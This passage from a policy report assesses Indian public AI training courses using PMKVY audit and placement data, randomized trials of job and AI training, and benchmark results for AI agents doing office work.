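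Publishing the lessons themselves would help even more, particularly those on deployment. Outside teachers could then see whether students learn to compare several companies' products or only to install one, and whether the exercises still work with a different model or platform. They could also reuse the material in colleges that have no agreement with Intel.

A list of tools or lessons would not show what students can do, so somebody has to test them. A certificate from the company that supplied the course is weak evidence, since the company has an interest in the result. NIELIT is a partner in the program, so it would be marking its own work if it set the exam. An outside examiner could give graduates a small job, such as the five-block invoice workflow, on a platform the course never used. Most would need extra time to learn the platform. If they could then build the workflow and explain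 where a person should approve the payment, their skills would have transferred.

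## Official records and audits of Indian skills training

Official records of earlier public courses show how many people enrolled, finished and passed, and in some cases how many found work, but they don't include skills tests of this kind. The largest set of records covers Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), India's main public scheme for short training courses, which the skills ministry has run in four phases since 2015. The current fourth phase includes courses for AI-related jobs.

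### AI courses under PMKVY

By June 30, 2026, 53,449 people had enrolled in AI-related courses under phase four of PMKVY, and 47.6% of them had earned a certificate. Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) reported these figures from the ministry's reply to parliament.

| Stage | People | Lost since previous stage | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
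| Enrolled | 53,449 | – | – |
| Trained | 39,104 | 14,345 | 27% |
| Assessed | 28,345 | 10,759 | 28% |
| Certified | 25,466 | 2,879 | 10% |

Failing the assessment accounted for only a small part of the loss of trainees, since nine in ten of those who took it passed. About half of the loss came before the end of training, and most of the rest came from people who finished training but had no assessment on record.

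These figures are a snapshot, and some of the 53,449 may still have been in training. But most of those missing at the first stage had probably left, because the 27% loss in the AI courses is close to the dropout rate across all of PMKVY's courses in information technology and related services. That rate was 25.9% of enrollment in late August, according to Business Standard's *Only 7% of candidates placed after PMKVY training, shows data* (2026). The second loss is more likely to include people waiting for an exam. In eight states during earlier phases, some trainees waited as long as 1,270 days, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). The final certification rate for the AI courses may therefore be somewhat above 47.6%.

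The largest AI course, for data quality analysts, pulls the average down. Only 31.9% of the 15,469 people enrolled earned a certificate, compared with 56.2% in the course for data scientists, 62% in the one for machine learning engineers and 71.9% in the one for DevOps engineers, who develop software and keep it running. Without the data quality analysts, the rate for the other AI courses is about 54%. The rate for phase four as a whole was 55% in late August, so most of the AI courses seem to have done about as well as courses in other subjects. Business Standard gives no reason for the low rate in the largest course. None of the five largest courses is specifically about agents, and the ministry chose them without a specific assessment of the demand for AI skills.

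### The national auditor's review

The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, examined the training and checks behind PMKVY certificates in a review of the scheme's first three phases, which ran from July 2015 to March 2022. Over that time the government released about 102 billion rupees for the scheme, and 11 million people earned certificates. The auditor submitted the review to parliament on December 18, 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary*.

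The main fieldwork took place between July and December 2022. The auditors read files at the ministry and at its skills corporation, NSDC, which ran most of the scheme. They also analyzed data from the scheme's online portal and examined how eight states had run the scheme. In seven of those states, they selected 90 training centers to inspect, found four of them closed, and surveyed 1,045 people still in training. In 2024 they followed up on the ministry's promises and tested some data from phase four, but did not review how the ministry was running that phase.

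The auditors also emailed 4,330 people who had earned certificates between 2019 and 2021, using the addresses in the portal, to ask how they had fared. More than a third of the emails bounced, and the auditors received 171 replies. Of these, 131 came from repeated addresses or addresses belonging to the training providers. The remaining 40 are too few to show how millions of graduates did, so the review is much better evidence about record-keeping than about careers.

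The bank details were worse than the email addresses. In phases two and three, the account field was blank, or held zeros or a placeholder, for 9.07 million of 9.59 million participants. Among the rest, 52,381 people shared 12,122 account numbers. These details mattered because the government owed each certified person 500 rupees. By October 2024 it had paid about 64% of them, which left more than 3.4 million people without the money. The ministry replied that it had made the field optional because of practical problems, and that it paid people through accounts linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, but this doesn't explain why so many people remained unpaid.

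Many people also received certificates they didn't qualify for on paper. The auditor counted 654,000 who were below the minimum age for their job role when training began, including 1,142 people under 18 on courses for drivers. In roles that required at least a ninth-grade education, 13% of certificate holders had less schooling than required, and the portal had no information for another 11%. Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they look, because the portal often didn't record which version of a role's requirements applied at the time, so the auditor used the latest one.

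One part of the scheme let large employers certify the existing skills of their own workers. A film business called Neelima Moving Pictures certified 33,493 people it described as employees in 2020, although its LinkedIn page listed a staff of two to ten. Its evidence included the same photographs for groups in different states. The ministry blamed human error and a database mix-up, among other things. These certificates involved no training, and the placement rate below excludes them, but they show that a certificate count can be unreliable when nobody checks it.

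### The 41% placement rate

The auditor found that 41% of the people who earned certificates through short-term training and special projects had found work, according to the portal. The base is 5.6 million people. It leaves out another 5.4 million who earned certificates for skills they already had, because that part of PMKVY wasn't meant to lead to a new job. The rate also varied a great deal between phases:

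| Phase | Base | Recorded placements | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2015–16 | 1.33 million certified | 223,000 | 17% |
| Two, 2016–21 | 4.04 million certified | 2.06 million | 51% |
| Three, 2021–22 | 245,000 certified | 33,000 | 13% |
| One to three | 5.61 million certified | 2.32 million | 41% |
| Four, to August 2026 | 2.85 million trained | 200,000 | 7% |

The 41% is therefore mostly a result from phase two, which accounts for nearly nine in ten of the placements.

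Other published rates for the first three phases use almost the same number of placements, about 2.4 million in the ministry's later count, but divide it by different totals. *Only 22% of candidates trained under PMKVY secured employment, shows data* (Mukherjee, 2026) divides it by all 11.1 million certificates. IndiaSpend's *DataViz* divides it by all 13.7 million people trained and gets 18%. Outlook Business' *Govt Trained 1.6 Crore Youth Under Skill Development Scheme* has 15% in its headline. That figure includes people trained in phase four but no placements from that phase. The article also gives 43% for people who earned certificates in short-term training. Careers360 reports 57% from a parliamentary committee, which implies a base of about 4.3 million. That happens to match the number certified in phases two and three alone. The 41% and 43% are the fairest of these figures, because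 their base includes only people the scheme was trying to place.

Some of the placements may not be real. In Kerala, the auditor checked two training providers' placement claims with the three companies named as employers. The companies confirmed five of the 49 reported hires and said they hadn't issued the appointment letters and pay slips for the rest. The state later recovered 2.2 million rupees and blacklisted both providers. A check of two providers in one state can't show how common false claims were, but providers everywhere had a motive to make them, since the last 20% to 30% of their payment depended on placements.

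The definition of a placement was also loose. To count a trainee as self-employed, a training center only had to supply a letter in which the trainee declared it. Self-employed tailors account for 233,000 placements, about a tenth of the total. Many may well have been earning a living from sewing, but the letters don't show how much work they had or whether it lasted.

### The 7% placement rate

The 7% placement rate reported in September 2026 comes from PMKVY's public dashboard, which on August 28 listed 200,224 placements and 2.85 million people trained. These totals fit phase four alone, although Business Standard describes the placement data as covering several phases. The Press Information Bureau reported that phase four had trained just over 2.5 million people by July 2025, and *Viksit Bharat needs skilled India, not just certified India* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a figure of 2.71 million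 by the end of that year. The whole scheme had trained more than 16 million.

The earlier placement rate of 41% is not directly comparable with phase four's 7%, because the first divides placements by certificates and the second divides them by everyone trained. Dividing phase four's placements by its 1.95 million certificates gives about 10%. Recent trainees have also had less time to find work.

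In phases two and three of PMKVY, training providers had to report placements to receive full payment. The ministry ended that link in phase four. Prokerala's *Nearly 1.11 crore candidates certified under PMKVY 1.0-3.0* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Jayant Chaudhary, told parliament in July 2026 that phase four does not monitor placements. According to Business Standard, the government instead follows people for a year after certification to see whether they are working or studying. The dashboard's placement count is therefore probably incomplete, and a person missing from it could be unemployed, in work or at college.

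Phase four may still have done poorly. Phase three recorded a placement rate of only 13%, even though it still paid providers for placements, which gave them a reason to report a higher figure. The pandemic may explain part of that low rate. The true rate for phase four could be anywhere from slightly above 7% to several times that.

### The government's replies and surveys

The ministry disputed some of the auditor's findings and accepted others. It attributed low placement in the states to economic uncertainty after the outbreak of COVID-19, and said the training aimed to make people employable. But in July 2022 it had written to NSDC that placement was poor mainly because job roles had been chosen without studying skills gaps or market demand. The letter is more persuasive than the later reply, because phase one also had a low placement rate and ended years before the pandemic, though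 it didn't reward placements until its second half.

On eligibility, the ministry suggested that some ages were data errors and that other people had found the training valuable. It also promised better controls in phase four, including identity checks through Aadhaar, unique identifiers for trainers and assessors, and the year of tracking. By January 2025, 85% of trainees had registered for biometric attendance. But when the auditor examined 945,000 phase four certificates in October 2024, it found 118,000 holders below the minimum age for their role. The regulator for vocational training has since dropped general age limits for most roles, which will reduce violations whether or not the checks improve.

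The Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship ended placement targets so that trainees would be free to choose their own careers. In *Flagship Skills Mission* (2025), a reply to parliament, it says phase four focuses on helping people choose "their varied career path". This makes some sense, because a job target can push people who want to start a business or continue studying into work they don't want. But the ministry could drop the target and still publish what trainees went on to do. Tiwari, who teaches management at Jawaharlal Nehru University, wants it to restore compulsory tracking of placements, wages and how long people stay in their jobs.

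Surveys of trainees and employers are more favorable than the audit. The most useful is NSDC's *Impact Evaluation of Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY) 2.0* (2025), which publishes a study that two outside firms completed in March 2019. The firms surveyed 1,626 people who had completed short-term training and earned a certificate, 1,599 who had trained without earning one, and a comparison group of 1,779 similar people who had not joined PMKVY. They then matched people by age, sex, caste, religion, education and family background.

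In the matched groups, 32% of certificate holders had work, compared with 23% of the comparison group. The certificate holders' average monthly income was also 15% higher, at 8,629 rupees against 7,474. More than 90% of trainees were satisfied with the teaching and the program overall, but only 36% of certificate holders were satisfied with the help they received in finding work. The certificate itself seemed to add little, since trainees who had one were only two percentage points more likely to have work than similar trainees who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

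NSDC acknowledges that the main weakness is that matching can't account for motivation. People who sign up for months of training may be keener to work than those who don't. The interviewers also found the comparison group through referrals, because no list of suitable people existed. Outside firms did the evaluation, but NSDC commissioned it and was running the scheme being evaluated.

The 32% is also well below the 51% placement rate in the official records for phase two. The survey counted people who had work at the time, while the records count anyone who had ever been placed. Some people had presumably left their jobs by the time of the survey, and 30% of trainees weren't looking for work. False claims could also explain part of the gap. Either way, a placement on record is a poor guide to whether someone has a job a year or two later.

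Two other official studies reported higher figures on narrower questions. A 2020 study by NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, found that 94% of the employers surveyed would hire more people with PMKVY training, according to India Education Diary's *Government Study Reveals Impact of Skill Training on Employment and Livelihoods*. The same article cites an evaluation by the Indian Institute of Public Administration in which 70.5% of the trainees surveyed had found work in the sector they wanted. The employers' answer is an encouraging sign of the trainees' quality, but it did not commit them to hiring anyone. The 70.5% depends heavily on which trainees the researchers reached, and the auditor's bounced emails suggest that this could be a serious problem.

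### PMKVY as a guide to the new courses

PMKVY belongs to a different ministry from the NIELIT and Intel program. Its short-term training lasts 200 to 600 hours and is for people who are unemployed or have left school or college early. In NSDC's survey, the average trainee was 24, and 53% came from households below the poverty line. The largest job roles included tailor, computer field technician and shop assistant. Even the IT courses were mostly elementary, with data entry accounting for 64% of IT certificates in the first three phases. The 42% placement rate for that sector is therefore weak evidence of the job prospects of someone who can build an agent.

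Agentic AI for Everyone may attract many people who already have jobs. A placement rate would be meaningless for them, and a better measure would be whether they use agents at work and get more done. Engineering Agentic AI Systems is closer to PMKVY because some learners will probably take it to get a job. If they are mostly graduates and programmers, more of them might find work than PMKVY's trainees did, but many would have found it without the course.

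Results also differ between public schemes for similar learners. In a training scheme for rural youth, about a third of trainees remained unplaced, according to Hindustan Times' *A third of skilling scheme trainees remain unplaced* (2026). This is much better than any PMKVY phase recorded, though the two schemes may count placements differently. The 41% figure, let alone the 7% one, should not be taken as the normal outcome of public training in India.

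PMKVY shows how a large training program can go wrong. The NIELIT and Intel courses could face similar problems if they expand quickly through hundreds of accredited institutes that each enroll their own students and report their own results. They would face fewer if NIELIT taught a few thousand people in its own centers. An online course would avoid the problem of closed classrooms, but more students would probably drop out.

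### Records of MeitY's programs and other online courses

FutureSkills Prime is a closer precedent. MeitY runs this online training platform with Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, and with support from 22 centers belonging to NIELIT and another public body, C-DAC. In an official reply of May 2025, the Directorate General of Employment (2025) reported that about 2 million people had signed up, of whom 865,000 had enrolled in a course and 410,000 had completed one. Those who completed a course were 47% of those who enrolled, almost the same as the certification rate in PMKVY's AI courses, but only 21% of those who signed up.

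The official totals conflict. A later reply from the Directorate General of Employment (2026) gives 1.86 million sign-ups and 337,000 completions, both lower than the figures from eight months earlier. Cumulative totals shouldn't fall, so the later reply probably repeats an older count. Between the two replies, Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt's FutureSkills PRIME Programme Benefits 15.78 Lakh Learners* (2025) reported that 1.58 million people had "benefited". That is nearly four times the number of completions in the May reply, so it must include many people who never finished a course.

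Certification rates for AI and big data courses alone look higher in some places. Over three years, 153,783 people in Andhra Pradesh enrolled and 108,895, or 71%, earned a certificate, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh leads nation in AI and big data certifications*. In Jammu and Kashmir, 416 of 786 candidates, or 53%, earned one, according to Kashmir Life's *786 Jammu Kashmir Candidates Trained in AI, 416 Certified Under FutureSkills PRIME*. Both articles draw on data that MeitY gave parliament in August 2026. That data shows about 315,000 enrollments in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu alone, nearly as many as the 320,000 that the Directorate General of Employment reported for the whole country in January. Either enrollment rose very quickly in a few months or the two bodies count it differently.

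The 13% certification rate is for a different program, the skills ministry's free Skilling for AI Readiness courses. About 29,800 of 230,000 learners had earned a certificate in the four courses, which opened in July 2025. TelecomLive reported that ministry officials said the rate was in line with free online courses elsewhere. Their defense is reasonable, since people can enroll in a free course out of curiosity and lose nothing by leaving.

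Official figures for the IndiaAI Mission mostly describe what the government has provided. The Press Information Bureau (2025) lists support for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, as well as NIELIT's labs. Shine found no clear completion figures for the labs. NIELIT's annual total of people trained doesn't show how many found work or used their training. Completion and employment figures for NIELIT's internship on agents would be better evidence about the Intel program than anything from PMKVY, because the internship has the same provider, a similar subject and probably similar learners.

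## Trials of job training and AI training

Even complete records of who finished a course and who found work would not show the course's effect on employment, because some graduates would have found work without it. To estimate how many, researchers follow a comparison group of similar people who didn't take the course. The most convincing studies are randomized trials, which assign people to training at random. Economists have run many of these on job training and a few on teaching people to use AI, but nobody seems to have completed one on teaching people to build agents.

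### Why trials need a comparison group

Suppose 1,000 people take a course and 410 of them find work. That is a placement rate of 41%, the same as the official figure for the first three phases of PMKVY. If 390 out of 1,000 similar people find work over the same months without the course, the course accounts for about 20 jobs. If only 300 of them do, it accounts for 110, but the placement rate is still 41%.

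It is hard to find untrained people who are similar to the trainees, including in motivation, which NSDC's survey of PMKVY couldn't match. A trial avoids this problem by drawing lots among, say, 2,000 applicants for 1,000 places, so that the groups with and without places have about the same number of motivated people.

The result can still mislead by chance, because the draw might put more employable people in one group. In this example, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.41 × 0.59/1000 + 0.39 × 0.61/1000), or about 2.2 percentage points. A course that adds 20 jobs could therefore appear to add 60, or to eliminate 20. To detect an effect that small reliably, a trial would need more than 9,000 people in each group. Few trials are close to that size, so reviews that combine many trials are more informative than any single result.

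Researchers usually count everyone offered training, including dropouts, because dropouts are rarely a random sample. This makes the effect look smaller than it is for people who finish. If half of those offered training finish, and the dropouts gain nothing, an effect of two jobs per 100 offers means four jobs per 100 people who finish.

### Job training in poorer countries

McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, reviewed studies of vocational training, wage subsidies, and help with finding or moving to a job. Many of the studies found no significant effect on either employment or earnings. In a World Bank blog post, *The Iron Law of ALMPs* (active labor market policies), McKenzie, an economist at the bank, summed up the review's 24 randomized trials by estimating that for every 100 people offered a program, perhaps two get jobs as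 a result.

At two extra jobs per 100 trainees, training is an expensive way to create employment. Public support for NIELIT's data labs could come to roughly 17,000 rupees per trainee, so each extra job would cost about 850,000 rupees. The labs may have other benefits, such as better pay for people who would have had jobs anyway, but researchers would have to measure them.

McKenzie's figure also makes it more likely that motivation explains part of the nine-point employment gap in NSDC's survey. Even if only half of the people offered training finish it, the figure implies a gain of about four points for those who do.

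In a later review, *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries*, Carranza and McKenzie (2024) also describe the typical effects in the first generation of evaluations as small. In a summary for VoxDev, a website on development economics, they are a little more optimistic about recent programs, which have tried new designs and new ways of choosing participants. Two jobs per 100 people is therefore a sensible first guess for an ordinary program, and a good program might do better. This guess applies to jobseekers, not to people who take a course and stay in the same job.

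Training for AI-related work may raise earnings less than general training. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues on American workers who had lost their jobs. Training raised earnings for workers from AI-exposed occupations, but those who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who trained more generally. Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25% to 40% of occupations, workers earn more by moving to more AI-intensive work. The positive returns came mostly from the latest years in the data, when employers were short of workers. The 29% figure is unlikely to carry over to Indian engineering graduates, who differ greatly from laid-off, low-income American workers, but their returns to training might also depend on a tight job market.

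### Two trials in India

In *Learning and Earning*, Maitra and Mani (2013) studied a subsidized training program for women from low-income households. The six-month course taught stitching and tailoring in two disadvantaged areas of New Delhi. The researchers interviewed the women before the training and twice afterward. Six months after the program, women who had been offered a place were six percentage points more likely to be employed than those who had not. They were also four points more likely to be self-employed, worked 2.5 more hours a week and earned more. The gains were still there at 18 months.

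The six-point effect is three times McKenzie's typical result. One likely reason is that a woman who can sew can sell her work to neighbors without waiting for an employer. A few graduates of the engineering course might freelance similarly, but a business needs to trust a stranger much more to let them automate its invoices than a neighbor does to let them hem trousers. The trial provides almost no evidence about office workers who already have jobs.

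In the second trial, *The Skills to Pay the Bills* (Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham, 2018) tested a soft-skills program for a company's female garment workers in Bengaluru. The sample was 2,703 workers, according to *Improving Productivity Through Soft Skills Training for Female Workers* by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. After the program, trained workers were 20% more productive than the comparison group, but their wages were only 0.5% higher, and they were no more likely to leave.

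Nearly all of the benefit therefore went to the employer. Twenty months after the start, the company had gained $321,145 from a program that cost $90,285, according to VoxDev's *The skills to pay the bills*. Adhvaryu and colleagues attribute the gap between productivity and pay to labor market frictions, which would include the difficulty of proving a new skill to another employer.

Communication skills on a sewing line differ greatly from workflow automation, so the 20% figure shouldn't carry over to an office, but the way the gains were divided could. If a clerk in the invoice office learns to build the five-block workflow and saves five hours a week, the employer decides whether those hours lead to higher pay, more invoices or fewer clerks. A certificate that other employers recognized would give the clerk a stronger bargaining position.

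### Training people to use AI

A trial can separate the effect of training from the effect of the tool only if the comparison group has the same AI. Chen and Bao (2026) ran such a trial in *Training for Technology*, with 164 law students who took an exam in spotting legal issues. One group had no AI, a second could choose to use a large language model, and a third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

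Access alone did not improve the students' results and was associated with shorter answers. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than the group that had access but no training. Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by persuading more students to use the model, and had less effect on how well they used it.

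Increased use of the model probably doesn't explain the whole result. If it did, the extra 15% of students who used the model would have had to gain 1.8 grade points each, or nearly two full letter grades, which is hard to believe. More likely, the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or chance exaggerated the result. With 164 students in three groups, 15% of a group is only about eight people.

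The trial suggests that awareness courses as short as NIELIT's two-hour one could help, at least where people already have a useful tool and are wary of it. Indian office workers may well be less wary than law students, in which case a short course would help them less. The trial also measured only one exam, so it can't show whether anyone was still using the model a month later.

The evidence from office workers is weaker. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run for Microsoft with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Half received ordinary training in its features, while the other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner" by giving it context and going back and forth instead of typing one request as if into a search engine. Each person then wrote a response to concerns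 about AI at the company, and another AI model graded it.

The thought-partner group scored 18.1 out of 20 on average and the ordinary group 17.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the thought-partner group, 77% of documents got perfect scores, compared with 62% in the ordinary group. However, 55% of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the ordinary group. Of the 194 people who started the day in each group, 67 in the thought-partner group and 76 in the ordinary group wrote a perfect document. The new training may have improved people's work, or the people who would have written weaker documents may have left without handing one in.

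Earlier the same day, the employees had worked in pairs on a plan for using AI in their department. Pairs in the thought-partner group had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The other pairs worked however they liked. Of the 97 pairs told to follow the procedure, 26 produced no document, compared with four of the 97 other pairs. Their plans scored 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others. Many pairs could not connect with each other, but even those who followed the procedure as intended scored well below the pairs who worked as they liked.

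All the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so tiredness may explain part of the gap. Farach and colleagues calculate that the gap is about three times what the time of day alone could explain. The AI grader also gave higher scores to longer documents. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone planning to teach thousands of people one way of working with AI. The employees did ordinary office writing with a common tool, so the warning should apply to Indian companies that use similar software, perhaps more strongly where internet connections are worse.

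People also differ in how much they gain from AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a trial in which participants resembling early-career office workers studied a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised performance on average, but unevenly. The ability to get useful answers from the model, discard the poor ones and check the rest predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people concept maps narrowed the differences.

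Anand recommends that companies provide short training in these abilities. This is reasonable advice, but the experiment tested access and maps, not the training. If the finding holds in India, NIELIT has less reason to restrict the no-code course to people with good marks. The finding is less reassuring about engineers, who need to know how software works to repair it.

Checking matters because AI is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others that look equally difficult. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits an influential experiment with management consultants, first circulated in September 2023. AI improved the consultants' work on tasks within its abilities and made it worse on a task outside them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a list of safe tasks would quickly go out of date. A course would do better to teach people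 how to test a tool on their own work.

AI can also help with the training itself. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a financial company that introduced software to give feedback on call-center staff and guide their training. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who already had the feedback with staff who didn't. Calls became 10% shorter, and newer workers improved most. Indian call centers could probably do something similar. But the staff in the study were learning to handle calls, so the result isn't evidence that lessons about AI make people faster.

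### Showing companies where to use AI

The largest gains came from a trial in which both groups received technical training. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) covers 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month online program. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, every startup received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and weekly three-hour practical sessions on topics that included agentic workflows. The two groups differed only in a separate one-hour weekly workshop, where half the startups studied standard business cases and the other half saw how particular companies had reorganized their work around AI, with diagrams of each process before and after.

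One of these cases resembled the invoice office. An accounts receivable company had an eight-step process in which clerks moved information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. The company used AI to link the steps and left the exceptions to people.

Startups that saw such cases found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 in the comparison group. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, though most of the increase came from the top tenth of companies, so a typical startup gained much less. Startups that saw the cases wanted about 40% less outside investment than the comparison group and about the same number of staff. Founders without technical training benefited too.

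This is good evidence that knowing where to use agents is a separate skill from knowing how they work. The trial can't show whether the technical sessions helped, because every startup had them. The results also don't carry over easily to employees. The median startup had four people, and its founder could change the whole process right away. A clerk in a large Indian company would need permission from several managers, and possibly from the purchasing department. The owner of a small shop or workshop is in a position much more like the founder's, and might get more from Agentic AI for Everyone than an office worker would.

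### Trials without results yet

Several larger trials should improve on this evidence. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) describes one with more than 700 relationship managers, who look after clients at the bank BBVA in Spain and Mexico. All of them have AI tools, and randomly chosen branches also get three hours of training built around the managers' daily work. The outcomes include time spent on paperwork, customer satisfaction, the scorecards that determine bonuses and, where the data allow, whether managers deploy agents. The trial can detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, which would move an average manager from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. It runs until June 2027, and its results should carry over reasonably well to Indian banks.

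*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with about 10,000 employees at one of Europe's largest banks. Some get short training sessions, some get emails encouraging them to use AI, some get both, and the rest get neither. The main measure is the number of messages each person sends to OpenAI's tools. Some of the investigators work for OpenAI, which benefits from more messages whether or not the employees' work improves. A person struggling with a bad agent might also send many messages. The trial was due to end in October 2026, but no results seem to be public.

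The trial most worth following for jobseekers is described in Ali and colleagues' *AI Integration in Hiring* (2026) and involves researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan. It gives an AI skills module to a random half of 1,304 job applicants and compares their test and interview scores with those of the other half. It also uses managers' reviews to track new hires for a year. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and can detect only fairly large effects.

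Three other trials are about agents or programming but don't test training. Bojinov's *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (2026) gives everyone an introduction to agents, then compares custom agents based on local knowledge with a centrally built agent and with ordinary Copilot. This comparison is relevant to the no-code course's basic assumption that people who know the work should build their own tools.

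Employees may not want to create agents trained on their own knowledge. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, are studying whether recognition and better promotion prospects persuade a consulting firm's employees to do so. They expect career worries to hold some people back. A course can't do much about these worries, but an employer who sends staff on one could promise that nobody will lose a job to an agent they built.

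In the third trial, held in India, Bennett and colleagues (2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT services company to different levels of AI access for a day of programming tasks. The participants included 2,556 people from departments such as sales and marketing, most of whom couldn't program. For half the tasks, participants had to work out what to build by interviewing a non-technical person. The results should show how much programming knowledge still matters when AI writes the code, which would help NIELIT decide whom to admit to the engineering course.

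### What the better programs had in common

In a review of labor-market programs published in the journal *Economía*, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that results depended on a program's length, payments to participants, individual follow-up and a focus on particular activities. The AI trials point to a few other features that may matter. None of this evidence isolates the effect of a single feature, because programs that differ in one, such as length, usually differ in many others.

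| Feature | Evidence for it | Public information on the NIELIT and Intel courses |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Levy Yeyati's review | None |
| Follow-up with each learner | Levy Yeyati's review | None |
| Employer involvement | Garment workers in Bengaluru | Intel is a partner; no employer has announced that it will send staff or hire graduates |
| Practice | Tailoring course in Delhi | Learners design and govern workflows; whether they use their own work is unknown |
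| Examples of reorganized work | Startup trial | Workflow automation is a topic; no case studies announced |

Employer involvement helped the garment company far more than its workers, so it doesn't by itself show that a course will raise pay. Someone choosing a course for higher pay would also need to know what happens to wages afterward.

How long training needs to be seems to depend on what it teaches. Ten minutes was enough to change how law students took an exam, but they already knew the law and only had to decide whether to use a tool. The women in Delhi spent six months learning a trade. A short version of Agentic AI for Everyone could plausibly get more people to try the AI their office already pays for. Engineering Agentic AI Systems has to teach a trade, and no trial so far gives reason to think a few hours would be enough.

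## How AI agents perform at work

The best AI agents of late 2026 can finish many realistic office tasks without help, but they fail often enough that someone still has to check their work. So graduates of either course will probably spend much of their time deciding which tasks to give agents, reviewing the results and fixing failures. How much trouble they have will depend mostly on the model they use and the tasks they give it.

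### How often agents finish their tasks

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests AI agents in 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. An agent had to handle a nine-hour workday of routine duties while advancing a project with parts that only colleagues could complete. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

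Results on other kinds of work vary even more. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), agents make payments. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers common audit tasks, and *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) requires agents to find one figure in an archive of scanned Treasury records. The Remote Labor Index, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes, compares agents' freelance projects with a paid professional's. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, reports on SWE-CoWork, a set of assignments at a simulated software company. The best models did as follows:

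| Work | Best result |
|---|---|
| Payments | 98.8% of tasks completed |
| Audit tasks | 69% of attempts right on every criterion |
| One figure from scanned records | 64.8% of attempts right |
| Freelance projects (mid-2026 models) | 16.1% at least as good as the professional's |
| Software assignments | Under 8% fully finished |

The software assignments were hard partly because the requirements were spread among 26 simulated colleagues, whose information sometimes conflicted. The leading agents passed about 63% of the tests of their code but completed almost none of the assignments. In the audit tasks, every model scored above 85% when partial credit counted, but partly correct work can be unacceptable in an office, for example when a payment goes to the wrong account.

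Bookkeeping is the closest of these fields to the invoice office, and slightly older models, at least, did poorly at it. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had accountants write 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. When they published in July, no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right on all eight tries.

These scores go out of date quickly. The best result on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on their research group's regular work, from graphic design to project planning, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The best agents averaged 65% in October. When a colleague tried something similar on his own job in February, AI failed every task.

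OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

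OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise may reflect better choices of task as well as better agents. This is encouraging for a training course, since people can learn to make those choices. Longer tasks also need more human attention. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over six months needed at least one human intervention.

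### From more activity to more output

Speeding up one step of a job doesn't always help an organization finish much more work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, developers with AI produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than those without it, and app downloads didn't rise to match.

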